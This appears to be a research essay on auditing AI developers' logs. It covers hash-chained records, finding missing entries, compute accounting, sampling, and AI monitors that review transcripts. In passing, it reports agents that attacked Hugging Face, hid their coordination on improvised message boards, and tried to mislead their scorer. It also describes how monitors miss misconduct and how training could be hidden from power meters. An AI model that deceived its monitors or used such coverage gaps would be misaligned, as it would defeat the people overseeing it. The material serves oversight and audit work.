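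*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) uses an invented company to show the value of having several systems write logs. The company requires a person to approve every attachment its agent emails. The agent's signed log shows that a user confirmed an email in the chat window, and the mail gateway's log shows that the email was delivered. But the approval server's log, which is complete for that period, contains no approval for it. An auditor with only the agent's log would have seen an intact record of what looked like an approved email.

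### Comparing designs for AI logs

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* grades evidence by who could change it undetected. An agent's own account gets 0. Ordinary logs controlled by the provider get 1 because they protect only against tampering by the agent. Signed records under roots that outsiders have witnessed get 2 because the provider can't rewrite them after publication. Grade 3 also requires hardware that certifies which program produced the record, which makes it hard to invent entries before publication unless someone breaks the hardware's security.

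The proposals for AI logs differ most in whom an auditor still has to trust:

| Design | Who could rewrite old entries unnoticed | Keys | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ojewale and colleagues | Anyone who can replace the log file | Signatures are optional | No speed measurements |
| *Identity-Bound Governance* | Anyone with the secret key | Writer and checker need the same key | Detected all 500 changes made without the key |
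| *aiAuthZ* | An administrator, unless an outsider has the latest hash | The agent has none | Chain stays valid after the contents of old entries are erased |
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | Nobody, once the root is public | The operator holds the decryption keys | About 48 microseconds per event |
| Dai and colleagues | The operator, unless another party has copies | The harness cannot write to the ledger | Found 64 of 66 alterations |

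*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) includes a secret key in every hash, so an attacker without the key can't recalculate the chain. Its tests used logs of only ten entries. The larger problem for a divided audit is that any auditor who can check the log could also forge entries, because both take the same key. Digital signatures avoid this because the key that checks them can't create them.

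*NovaFabric* signs the complete record of an agent's session and adds a trusted timestamp. To create the timestamp, an outside service signs the record's hash together with the date, which proves that the record existed by then. Bindschaedler and colleagues prefer a blockchain for disputes between companies with no intermediary they both trust. They concede that a timestamp service or transparency log may be cheaper and simpler when the parties have agreed on auditors in advance, as is usual in a divided audit.

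At one event per second, publishing a root after every 100 events leaves at most 100 seconds of history that an intruder could rewrite. They estimate that publishing this often for 100,000 events would cost $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain and $2.30 on a network built on top of it.

Hashing itself is fast. *AuditWeave* (2026) measured 22.42 microseconds per event, or about 44,600 events a second on one processor core. A developer that logged a billion events a day would average about 11,600 a second. At the 512 bytes per event that Bindschaedler and colleagues report, those events would take up 512 gigabytes a day. Bindschaedler and colleagues also report a median time of 48 microseconds per event, but every hundredth event is delayed by around 30 milliseconds while the software builds a tree and signs its root. Unless this happens in the background, it limits one recorder to roughly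 3,000 events a second.

A log can lose records when several processes write to it at once. The system in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* lost almost a third of its records with eight writers. Making the processes take turns, and confirming that each record had reached the disk, reduced the loss to zero but made each write take about 4.5 times as long. Searching also slowed as the log grew. At 50,000 entries, finding a recent one took 164 milliseconds. Searching from the end cut this to less than one millisecond, but finding the oldest entry still took 228 milliseconds.

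A large AI company would have far more than eight processes writing at once. It could give each process its own chain and combine the latest hashes under one root every minute, so that no process has to wait for another. The root would fix the order of events within each chain, but auditors would depend on the computers' clocks to order events that occurred less than a minute apart in different chains.

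## How can auditors tell that records are missing?

Hashes leave the completeness problem largely unsolved. To give strong assurance, auditors must also know that no missing record would change their conclusions. Brundage and colleagues think this is very hard to establish because actions that leave few traces can have large consequences, such as an employee disabling a safety feature or carrying a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. Omissions can be deliberate or accidental, and both are hard to rule out.

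### Four ways to lose a record

Suppose an agent ran a dangerous command on 3 March, but none of the auditors has a record of it. There are four possible reasons:

1. The system never logged the command, perhaps because the logging software doesn't cover that tool.
2. The system logged it, but someone deleted the log or its retention period ended.
3. The company still has the log but did not declare it. It may be hiding the log, or it may not know that a researcher has it on a local disk.
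4. The company declared the log but gave it to no auditor. Ana's part ends on 2 March, for example, and Ben's begins on 4 March.

Repairs can also destroy evidence. On 6 July 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI replaced the software repository that its agents had been using as a message board. OpenAI says this erased all the messages. Wijk and colleagues saw only one transcript from before that date, and had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that they were not missing any critical steps from the preceding ten days.

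The available methods detect different gaps:

| Method | Never logged | Deleted or expired | Not declared | Not delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence numbers and expected counts | Only if the event got its number before the failure | Yes, unless the end of the log is gone | Only if all logs share one series of numbers | Yes |
| Published hash and total | No | Yes, if the deletion came after publication | No | Yes |
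| Comparison with outside records, including cross-tracing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test requests from the auditors | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Interviews and whistleblowing | If someone noticed | If someone knows | If someone knows | If someone knows |

Outside records can reveal all four gaps, but only for events they contain. A mismatch also doesn't show which gap caused it, so auditors still have to investigate.

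### Counting what should be there

The simplest check is to number the events, as accountants do with cheques and invoices. If a log contains entries 1, 2, 3 and 5, entry 4 is missing. However, the system has to assign the number before the event can be lost, so each process needs to number its own events before sending them to the log. If the logging program numbers records as it saves them, an event lost on the way leaves no gap.

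Auditors should also check how their own software handles damaged records. The test of simultaneous writers in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* also produced 12 broken lines. Software that reads such a log may skip broken lines without warning unless it counts them separately.

As with a hash chain, the numbers don't show whether someone has deleted the last entries. If the software writes a short entry every minute, even when nothing happens, auditors can notice when a log ends too early.

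Auditors can also calculate how many records to expect. An evaluation with 500 tasks and four attempts at each should produce 2,000 transcripts, so if the company delivers 1,960, it has to explain the other 40. A training run of 100,000 steps that logs every tenth step should produce 10,000 entries, or more if it crashed. After a crash at step 41,000, a run that restarts from a checkpoint at step 40,000 logs the same thousand steps twice. If hardware records show the crash but the training log has no repeated steps, a person or program has probably removed the first set of entries for those steps.

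Numbering all of a company's training runs in one series would also help expose undeclared ones. If the company declares runs 116, 117 and 119, the auditors can ask about run 118. This works only if employees can't start a run without taking a number.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* recommends labeling every important record with whether the process that produced it finished, what population it came from, and what was excluded and why, to prevent misunderstandings about what a delivery contains. Without these facts, auditors should not generalize from the record beyond what it directly covers. The developer's account of these facts may be wrong, but it gives auditors specific claims to test.

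Wijk and colleagues checked one such exclusion. OpenAI's copy of the agents' message board had about 20 million entries, but the investigators received only the 1.2 million that began with "zz", the agents' usual prefix. They worked with an OpenAI researcher to examine the other 18.8 million and concluded that these did not look like intentional communication.

### Starting outside the log

To find sales missing from a company's ledger, financial auditors start with the delivery notes and look for each one in the ledger. To check that recorded sales were real, they do the reverse, picking entries from the ledger and looking for the delivery notes. This second test can't reveal a missing sale, because there is no ledger entry to pick. To find hidden debts, auditors look at payments made shortly after year-end, since some may be for bills the company should have recorded earlier.

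The same applies to AI logs. An auditor who picks 50 runs from a company's list of declared training runs, and confirms every detail, has learned nothing about undeclared runs. The auditor should also start with records that other people or systems keep for their own purposes, such as:

- **Job records.** The scheduler (the program that assigns processors to jobs) should have an entry for every run, and each one should have a training log.
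- **Bills.** If customers paid for 50 billion tokens in February but the deployment logs contain only 47 billion, the company has to explain the other 3 billion.
- **Network traffic.** If a firewall recorded a 40-gigabyte upload from an agent's sandbox, the agent's transcript should contain a command that caused it.
- **Public statements.** Brundage and colleagues suggest comparing public and private documents. If a research post gives results for a model that isn't on the declared list, the auditors should ask for its records.

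Comparing the deployment log with billing records can reveal missing requests only if the two are independent. If the billing system gets its totals from the log, a request missing from the log will also be missing from the bill, and the two will still agree.

Electricity use is a promising outside record because a meter doesn't depend on the developer's software. In synchronous training, thousands of chips repeatedly calculate and exchange results together, which produces a rhythm in the building's power use. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a program that follows this rhythm even as its pace changes. The program needs at least two meter readings a second. In simulations where the operator claimed only to be answering users' requests and did nothing to hide its training, the program detected at least 96% of training runs with a false-alarm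 rate of 1%.

They also tested eight ways of hiding the rhythm, and only extreme variation in the amount of work per step succeeded. In its strongest form, this hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. But over a whole day the program caught at least 87% of such runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In small-scale training, an operator who hid the rhythm needed 93–267% more computing to get an equally good model. These results depend on simulated power data, so a real data centre with many jobs and cooling systems might be harder to monitor. The meter also can't show what the model learned, or whether an auditor has received the training log.

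### Accounting for every chip-hour

Compute accounting compares the total work done by a company's chips with the work that its declared activities explain. Ideally, the declared uses add up to 100% of the total, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). A developer could also show that it had not trained a model above a certain size by providing verified receipts for all its workloads, according to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025). The receipts would have to show that no workload contributed to such a model and that the workloads together used the data centres' full capacity.

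In practice, some chip time will remain unexplained. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the operator then has to argue that the unverified chip-hours are too few to carry out a violation.

Suppose a company has 10,000 chips and the audit covers 90 days, which gives 21.6 million available chip-hours. Declared runs, including those that serve customers, account for 92% of them. The remaining 8% is about 1.7 million chip-hours, equivalent to running 800 chips for all 90 days or all 10,000 for about a week.

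To estimate what someone could do in that time, the auditors can use a formula that *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives for cloud companies:

Operations = peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × active seconds × number of chips

If each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at half that speed, the unexplained time is enough for about 3.1 × 10²⁴ operations. EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The auditors can therefore rule out a hidden run of that size on these chips in these 90 days.

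Dividing the audit could make this conclusion misleading. If four auditors each check one quarter of the year and find the same 8% gap, each can truthfully rule out such a run. But the four gaps together leave room for 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is enough for such a run. The same problem arises when a customer divides its work among several cloud companies. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* therefore suggests that cloud companies share information about suspicious patterns, as banks do to detect fraud.

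The 8% may have an innocent explanation:

| Explanation | Innocent or concerning? | What the auditors could check |
|---|---|---|
| Chips were idle or broken | Innocent | Power use and fault records |
| Runs crashed and repeated some steps | Innocent | Training logs and checkpoints |
| Software recalculated results to save memory | Usually innocent | Settings, and a repeat of part of the run |
| Chips were less efficient than the auditors assumed | Usually innocent | Measured speed of a sample run |
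| Employees did not declare small experiments | Depends on the experiments | Job records and interviews |
| The company secretly trained a model or removed a model's safeguards | Concerning | Job records, power use and stored checkpoints |
| Employees secretly used an unreleased model | Concerning | Job records and network traffic |
| An intruder or an AI agent took over some chips | Concerning | Security logs |

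Efficiency alone could account for the entire gap. One method in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calculates the time that a declared run should have taken:

Chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × share of peak achieved)

If the auditors assume 50% of peak speed but the chips actually achieve 46%, declared runs that filled every available hour will seem to account for only 92% of the time. If the auditors assume 46% and the chips achieve 50%, declared runs that took 92% of the time will seem to account for all of it, and the company could hide other runs in the remaining 8%. The second error is worse, so the method uses high estimates for both peak speed and efficiency. This causes more false suspicion but leaves less time in which to hide runs.

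Recalculating results to save memory is also hard to interpret, because a company could disguise other work as recalculation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that physical limits on the connections between chips would avoid this difficulty. If a group of chips can't exchange data quickly enough with other chips, it can't join them in one large training run, even if the company hasn't accounted for all of the group's computing time.

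Compute accounting is much less effective against small violations. In this example, even a 0.1% gap would leave 21,600 chip-hours unaccounted for, equivalent to 900 chips running for a day. That is probably enough to retrain a model to ignore some of its safety rules. In the scheme of Brundage and colleagues, auditors can't detect undisclosed training runs at the level where an audit lasts several months. At the next level, they could detect major ones if the compute accounting is good enough, and only at the highest level could they detect relatively small ones.

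### Estimating what is missing from both records

Cross-tracing compares individual events instead of totals. With two independent records, auditors can also estimate how many events are in neither.

Suppose agents' transcripts contain 900 downloads and a firewall log contains 800, of which 720 are in both. The transcripts therefore contain 720 of the firewall's 800 downloads, or 90%. If they also contain 90% of all downloads, the total is 900 ÷ 0.9, or 1,000. In general, if the records contain *n*₁ and *n*₂ events, with *m* in common, the estimated total is

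N ≈ n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

Together the two records contain 900 + 800 − 720 = 980 different downloads, so about 20 of the estimated 1,000 are in neither. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking the fish they catch, releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

The estimate assumes that an event's chance of being in one record doesn't depend on whether it is in the other, but often it does. Suppose there were another 200 downloads from a sandbox where both logging systems had failed. The three counts would not change, so the auditors would still estimate 1,000 downloads when the true number was 1,200. When both records tend to miss the same events, the estimate is too low, which makes the logs look more complete than they are. In an AI audit, the estimate is more likely to be too low than too high, because one network failure or one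 careful intruder can affect several logs.

The estimate is too high if the records tend to cover different events, or if auditors fail to recognise matches. If they overlooked 60 of the 720 shared downloads, they would calculate a total of 1,091 and greatly overestimate how many records are missing. Matching can be difficult. When OpenAI repeated the investigators' search for who wrote 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack, it found six instead of three.

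Small samples also leave a lot of uncertainty. The investigators found three matches in 15, or 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 48%, so the result is reasonably compatible with any true share in that range. The chance of finding three or more matches would be only 2.5% if the true share were 4.3%, as would the chance of finding three or fewer if it were 48.1%.

Suppose the auditors have 300 records and find three matches in 15, a share of 20%. They would estimate that 1,500 records exist, but the interval would run from about 620 to 7,000. With 60 matches in 300, the estimate would be the same, but the interval would narrow to about 1,200–1,900. Even if auditors trace 100 randomly chosen events and find all of them, about 3% of events could still be missing, or 360 out of 12,000.

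### Did certificate monitors find everything?

An auditor can also miss records that are in a log but don't appear in the search results. This matters in Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for website certificates, because most website owners would have to rely on an outside monitor to search the logs. In 2018, following even the smallest sufficient set of logs meant processing about 5 million records, or 28 gigabytes, a day.

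Li, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Certificate Transparency in the Wild*, tested five monitors by searching for the certificates of 6,000 websites (the 1,000 most popular and 5,000 chosen at random from the top million). They analysed 3,000,431 certificates and the data in 88 logs. No monitor returned complete results for all the sites, and for some sites even the combined results of all five were probably incomplete. A false certificate could therefore be in a public log without the website's owner ever finding it.

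Andrew Ayer, the founder of SSLMate, which runs one of the monitors, disputed this in an online forum. Kimura (2023) had cited a later version of the study there in April 2023, in *Reliability of Monitors*, and asked whether anyone had solved the problem. Ayer replied that the researchers had read only the first of several pages of results. He also wrote that some of the "missing" certificates were ones no browser would accept, and that many were preliminary versions that his service deliberately replaces with the final certificate. According to Ayer, the researchers could not show him a single valid certificate that was missing.

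Ayer has a commercial interest, and his reply concerns only one of the five monitors. But his criticisms are plausible, and if he is right, the study is weaker evidence against SSLMate. *SoK* (2023), a survey of transparency logs, still warns that monitors can't guarantee complete results. In a later 52-day trial, a program compared results from six monitors and flagged 14 potential faults in their design or implementation, so the concern doesn't depend only on the disputed counts.

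An auditor of AI logs could easily make the mistakes that Ayer describes. Someone who reads only the first 1,000 results of a database search, or counts a draft and its final version as separate records, will report gaps that don't exist. Before accusing a developer of withholding records, auditors should name a few of the records that seem to be missing and ask the developer where they are.

*Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026) proposes that monitors give receipts to log operators. If a monitor then ignores a false certificate, the receipt can help prove that the monitor was at fault. The website's owner is well placed to check this, but it is hard to make sure the owner gets the receipt. In a divided AI audit, each auditor could likewise sign for the records they receive. If someone later found a dangerous transcript, the receipts would show whether the company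 had withheld it or an auditor had overlooked it.

The same paper suggests that website owners could pose as ordinary users to test the system. Similarly, auditors of an AI service could open a customer account, send requests, keep copies, and later look for those requests in the deployment logs. If 5% of all requests were missing at random, 60 test requests would have only about a 5% chance of all appearing. The test works only if the developer cannot recognise the account, and it covers only the kinds of request the auditors send.

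### What the law requires companies to keep

The EU's AI Act requires some logs, so auditors can ask for them. Under Article 12, a high-risk AI system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require the system's provider and the organisation using it to keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws, especially data protection laws, provide otherwise.

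These duties do not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus on AI, an EU law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them. For high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, they will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

Even once they apply, the rules won't cover much of what an auditor of a large AI developer needs. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its use, so an ordinary chatbot or programming agent may not qualify. The Act also generally exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market. Developers of general-purpose models have to document the computing used for training, but the Act doesn't require them to keep the training logs or checkpoints supporting that figure. The log-retention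 rules probably wouldn't have covered OpenAI's hacking tests in July 2026 either.

Six months may also be too short. If misuse begins in January and someone discovers it in September, the company may already have lawfully deleted the January and February logs. Auditors should ask for the company's deletion schedules at the start and get it to suspend deletion of anything relevant. The retention rules don't require hash chains, sequence numbers or a copy outside the company's control, so a company could comply with them and still have logs that nobody can check for completeness.

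### Customers whose conversations nobody keeps

Some business customers buy AI services on the condition that the provider does not store their prompts or the model's answers. A hospital may want this to protect patients. The provider may still have bills and technical data about the requests, so auditors can count the conversations even though they can't read them.

Auditors should include requests that the provider doesn't keep in the total. Suppose a service handles 100 million requests a month, and 30 million come from customers whose records aren't kept. Auditors who read 700,000 of the other requests have covered 1% of the available requests but only 0.7% of the total. More importantly, they have no evidence about the 30 million. They can't assume that those are similar to the rest, because a customer who intends to misuse the service has a good reason to choose an arrangement under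 which the provider keeps nothing.

The provider could run an automatic check on each conversation before deleting it and keep only the result. Auditors could test the check with their own requests, but they couldn't search the deleted conversations for a danger that nobody had thought of at the time. Alternatively, the customer could keep the conversations while the provider keeps only their hashes, each made with a random string. An auditor with the customer's permission could then confirm that the customer's copies were genuine. If the customer had deleted a conversation, the auditor could tell from its hash that it was missing but couldn't recover its contents.

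### Asking the people who were there

Employees may know about records that no search would find. Auditors can ask several people separately which models they trained or used in a given month, then compare the answers with the declared list. Wijk and colleagues had transcripts only from July onward, with one exception, but OpenAI researchers told them that the models had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May.

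Interviews are less useful when the few people who know that records are missing want to hide it. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend protected channels for whistleblowers and, at the highest level of assurance, rewards for anyone who reveals theft or unaccounted-for computing. Rewards could help expose small violations that compute accounting misses, such as an employee copying weights to a USB stick. But they work only if someone notices the violation, and nobody at OpenAI noticed its agents attacking Hugging Face in time to stop them.

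Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should count it against a company if it refuses access without a good reason. In financial auditing, an auditor who can't get enough evidence has to qualify the opinion or decline to give one. An AI auditor who asks about training run 118 and gets no answer should likewise report that, rather than treat the disclosed runs as the complete set.

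## How much must be read, and can AI systems do the reading?

Even when auditors have a complete and unaltered log, they usually can't read all of it. How much they need to read depends mainly on how rare the problem is, and little on how large the log is.

### The chance of finding one bad record

Call a record bad if an auditor who reads it would report it, and suppose that a share *p* of a very large log is bad. If Ana reads one record at random, she misses the problem with probability 1 − *p*. If she reads *n* records, she misses it every time with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Her chance of finding at least one bad record is therefore

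P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of records are bad, an auditor who reads 100 random records has a 63% chance of seeing at least one bad record, and one who reads 300 has a 95% chance. If a fraction *p* of records are bad, the number *n* she must read for a 95% chance satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. For small *p*, *n* is very close to 3/*p*, so a 95% chance of seeing a problem that occurs once in a million records requires about three million random records. If each record is 1,000 tokens long, a person who reads 330 tokens a minute would need about 76 working years to read them.

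By the same rule, if Ana reads 3,000 random records and finds no bad ones, she can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about one record in 1,000 is bad. In a log of 100 million records, that still allows for almost 100,000 bad ones.

The formula assumes that each draw leaves the share of bad records unchanged. But Ana will not read the same record twice, and this matters when her sample is a large part of the log. If *B* of the *N* records are bad, then

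P = 1 − C(N − B, n) ÷ C(N, n)

where C(*N*, *n*) is the number of ways to choose *n* records from *N*. The fraction is the share of possible samples that contain no bad record. With a single bad record, the formula reduces to *n*/*N*, so reading 5% of the log gives a 5% chance of finding it. With several, the result is close to 1 − (1 − *n*/*N*)ᴮ.

For a problem that occurs once in a million records, the number Ana must read for a 95% chance is:

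| Records in the log | Bad records | Records to read | Share of the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | 950,000 | 95% |
| 10 million | 10 | 2.59 million | 26% |
| 100 million | 100 | 2.95 million | 3% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 2.99 million | 0.3% |

Coverage of 0.3% can therefore be as good as coverage of 95% for showing that a problem exists, but it is much worse for finding every case. In the log of a billion records, Ana's sample would contain about three of the 1,000 bad records, and the rest would remain unread.

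### Reading more where the danger is

Auditors who sample the whole log at random spend most of their time on harmless records. In stratified sampling, they divide the log into groups, called strata, and draw a random sample from each. If they read a larger share of the records in groups they consider more dangerous, the sampling is also risk-based.

Suppose that 600 of the 12,000 transcripts from February come from agents with internet access, and that six of those 600 show an agent trying to break into another company's computers. If the auditors draw 300 transcripts from the whole log, they have a 14% chance of finding at least one of the six. If they draw 200 from the agents with internet access and 100 from the rest, the chance rises to 91% for the same amount of reading.

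The auditors' guess about the danger could be wrong. If the six transcripts are among the other 11,400, because some agents had internet access that nobody knew about, the chance falls to 5%. Auditors should therefore read some records from every group, including those that look safe.

They also have to weight the results. If they find two bad transcripts among the 200 and none among the 100, the best estimate is that 1% of the 600 are bad, or six transcripts. If they treated all 300 as one random sample, they would apply a rate of two in 300 to the whole log and estimate 80 bad transcripts.

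### Records that come in groups

Conversations from the same account resemble one another, and so do repeated attempts at the same task. An auditor who reads whole accounts may therefore learn much less from 300 transcripts than from 300 chosen separately.

Suppose the 12,000 transcripts come from 1,000 accounts with 12 transcripts each, and 120 transcripts are bad. If the auditors draw 300 individual transcripts, their chance of finding a bad one is about 95%. If all 120 bad transcripts come from ten accounts, and the auditors instead draw 25 accounts and read everything in them, they still read 300 transcripts, but their chance of finding a bad one is only about 22%.

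Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect:

Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here *m* is the number of records read per account, and ρ measures how similar records from the same account are, from 0 (no more alike than any others) to 1 (identical). With 12 records per account and ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 3.2, so 300 such records give an estimate of the failure rate about as precise as 94 independent records would.

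Auditors who read only single transcripts can miss a plan that a customer spread over many conversations. A reasonable compromise is to sample individual transcripts at random, then read the rest of the account or run whenever one looks suspicious. The auditors should leave the extra transcripts out of their estimate of the rate, because those transcripts were not chosen at random.

### Ten auditors and one sample

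If ten auditors each read a random 5% of the log without coordinating, together they cover about 40% of the records. Each auditor misses a given record with probability 0.95, so all ten miss it with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If they coordinate so that no two of them read the same record, the same amount of reading covers 50%.

Auditors can use the repeated reading to see how often they disagree, since about 8.6% of the records have at least two readers. But they can do this with less repetition. If they assign 1% of the log to two auditors each and every other record they read to one, they cover 49% of the log and still have 120 of the 12,000 transcripts on which to compare judgements.

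The auditors should also report coverage for each part of the log. Suppose each auditor receives a tenth of the customers. If nine of them read 55% of their records and the tenth reads 5%, the overall coverage is 50%. But if one bad transcript is in the tenth auditor's part, the chance of finding it is only 5%.

### Who should draw the sample

A developer that draws the sample in private could repeat the draw until it liked the result, as it could when dividing the records. Even if a sample of the chosen size has a 95% chance of containing a bad record, one draw in 20 will contain none on average. After 59 draws, the developer would have a 95% chance of having found a sample with no bad records, and that sample could also have come from a fair draw.

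An auditor who draws alone could also influence the result, or could leak the selection early. The auditors can avoid both problems by drawing the sample together:

1. The company publishes the root hash of the log and the total number of records.
2. Each auditor chooses a secret random number and publishes its hash.
3. The auditors reveal their numbers and combine them into one number, called the seed.
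4. A program hashes the seed together with each record's position in the log, and ranks the records by the result.
5. The first auditor reads the first 5% of the ranking, the second reads the next 5%, and so on.

Anyone can repeat the last two steps to check the selection. One honest auditor is enough to make the seed unpredictable, because the others have to commit to their numbers before they see that auditor's. A participant who dislikes the result could still refuse to reveal a number, so the auditors need to agree beforehand on a replacement, such as the result of a public lottery drawn later.

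The company has to publish the root before the records are drawn, just as it does before auditors draw lots for their parts, so that it can't edit the log to suit the draw. It should also protect every selected record from automatic deletion until the auditors have received it.

### What an AI reader finds

AI systems can read far more than people can, but when problems are rare, most of what even a good reader flags will be false alarms. If 100 of ten million transcripts are bad, an AI reader that flags 90% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others will flag 90 bad transcripts and about 10,000 harmless ones.

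| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | About 10,000 | About 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |

Fewer than one in 100 of the AI reader's flags is correct, but the reader is still very useful. The 10,090 flagged transcripts contain 90 bad ones, while the same number of random transcripts would contain only 0.1 on average. At ten minutes each, a person could check all the flagged transcripts in about 1,700 hours, slightly less than a working year.

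Setting the reader to flag more transcripts sharply increases the auditors' checking time. If it flagged 99% of the bad transcripts but also 1% of the harmless ones, the auditors would catch nine more bad transcripts but get 90,000 more false alarms, and their checking time would rise from less than one working year to more than eight. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% is also optimistic for some tasks. At the 1.47% rate that Brown, Bhargav and colleagues measured for their monitor, there would be 147,000 false alarms.

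A second AI reader could check the flags. If it had the same error rates as the first reader and its mistakes were independent of the first's, it would keep 81 of the 90 true cases and only about ten of the 10,000 false alarms. However, it is difficult to get a second reader whose mistakes are independent.

AI reading isn't free either. The $400,000 of credits that Wijk and colleagues used comes to about $300 per transcript.

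### Measuring what the reader misses

People can measure false alarms by checking a random sample of flagged transcripts. In the example, a sample of 500 should include four or five true cases. Missed cases are much harder to measure this way. Only ten bad transcripts remain among almost ten million unflagged ones, so a person who reads 10,000 of these at random has about a 1% chance of finding any.

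Auditors can instead test the AI reader by planting transcripts they know to be bad. They should add these to the reader's queue, because adding them to the company's log would change its root. If the reader flags 90 out of 100 planted transcripts, the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate on such cases runs from about 82% to 95%.

The words "on such cases" matter because the auditors can only plant problems they have thought of. They should disguise the test cases as ordinary work, vary their length, and include several kinds of misconduct. Some cases should contain text meant to persuade the AI reader that nothing is wrong, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to mislead their scorer.

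If the AI reader gives every transcript a score, auditors can also re-read a few hundred that scored just below the threshold for a flag, where missed cases should be most common. They should read some with very low scores too, because an AI reader that fails to recognize a whole kind of misconduct may score it as harmless. Ideally, the auditors would not know the scores, so that the scores can't influence them.

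### When every auditor uses the same model

Ten auditors who give the same transcript to the same model will probably all get the same opinion. Three independent readers who each miss 10% of bad transcripts would all miss the same one only about once in a thousand, but three AI readers with the same miss rate that make the same mistakes would all miss one in ten.

A more realistic case is somewhere in between. Suppose eight of the 100 bad transcripts use a trick that neither of two AI readers recognises, and each reader also misses two that the other finds. Each reader finds 90, and together they find 92. If their mistakes were independent, we would expect them to find 99 together.

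An estimate of how many bad transcripts both readers missed would be too low, as it is for two logs that share a gap. Each reader finds 90 of the 100 bad transcripts, and they have 88 in common, so the estimated total is 90 × 90 ÷ 88, or about 92.

Planted cases can expose such shared mistakes. If two readers each miss 20 of 200 planted cases and their mistakes are independent, they should have about two misses in common. If they have 15 in common, the second reader adds little. Auditors should compare the readers separately for each kind of misconduct, because two readers may make different mistakes about fraud but the same mistakes about sabotage.

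Using models from different developers may help, but models trained on similar data can still miss the same cases. Auditors should therefore also give some of the planted cases to people. If the people find most of the cases that both models miss, the auditors know where human reading is worth paying for.

### Reading the text or looking inside the model

An AI reader may also do better with information that the transcript doesn't contain. Besides testing classifiers, Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to detect lies by four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. In the training examples, the language model had been told either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user about whether a statement was true. The detectors received the user's question and the model's reply, but not that instruction.

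The experiment varied the number of training transcripts from 100 to 3,000, along with the information given to the detector. The detector first received only the text, then a summary of the probabilities the model had assigned to its own words, and finally the activity of the model's hidden layers, the intermediate stages of its calculation. The measure of performance was AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

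The average AUC was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer. Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average. A detector 25 times larger added at most 0.035 when it had 3,000 transcripts to learn from.

For this task, a small amount of access to the model was worth more than 30 times as many transcripts. The researchers got the hidden activity by running the saved transcripts through the model again. An auditor could do the same with old logs but would need the right checkpoint, which someone else may hold if the audit is divided.

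The tests on classifiers also suggest roughly how many queries are enough. In the fairness test, raising the number of queries from four to 100 usually reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 with the larger detectors, compared with 0.01 to 0.03 for full access to the internals. In the test for substituted responses, extra queries helped up to about 100 per classifier, but not at all if the detector saw only yes-or-no predictions.

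The lie detectors did much worse on kinds of lie absent from their training examples. With maximum data and full access, the average AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind, in which a model under pressure gives a different answer than it normally would, the detectors for two of the models did no better than guessing. When the detectors had access to hidden layers, training them on more transcripts slightly reduced their average performance on new kinds of lie, possibly because they learned details specific to the kind they were trained on.

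This is a serious concern for auditors who test an AI reader with planted cases, because the reader could detect one kind of deception almost perfectly and be nearly useless against another. But the detectors in this experiment were small, with at most 30,000 parameters per block. A large language model that reads and reasons about a transcript may adapt better to new kinds of misconduct.

### When the developer has already done the reading

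Developers use AI systems to monitor their own agents, so an auditor may receive the monitor's results with or instead of the transcripts. A high coverage figure can be misleading. Suppose a developer monitors 99% of its agents' activity and the monitor catches 80% of the misconduct it reads. If misconduct is equally common in monitored and unmonitored activity, the developer finds about 79% of it. If half of all misconduct is in the unmonitored 1%, perhaps because an agent found a tool that the monitor doesn't cover, the developer finds only 40%.

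An auditor should therefore ask four things about a monitor:

- Which models, tools and groups of employees does it cover?
- Does it read whole transcripts or only summaries, and does it see the agents' reasoning?
- How many planted cases did it catch, and who designed them?
- How many flags did people examine, and how long did that take?

A monitor that raises 10,000 alarms a day, correct or not, is of little use to a team that can check 100. Outside review can find problems that the developer missed, as it did in the OpenAI pilot that Reuters described. An auditor who mostly wants to find such problems should draw a separate random sample of transcripts, including unflagged ones, rather than start from the developer's alarms.

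### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

The most detailed public argument about how many AI logs to examine comes from a lawsuit in which The New York Times and other publishers accuse OpenAI of copyright infringement. The publishers want to know how often ChatGPT reproduced or relied on their articles. Although they are OpenAI's opponents, they face the same sampling problem as independent auditors.

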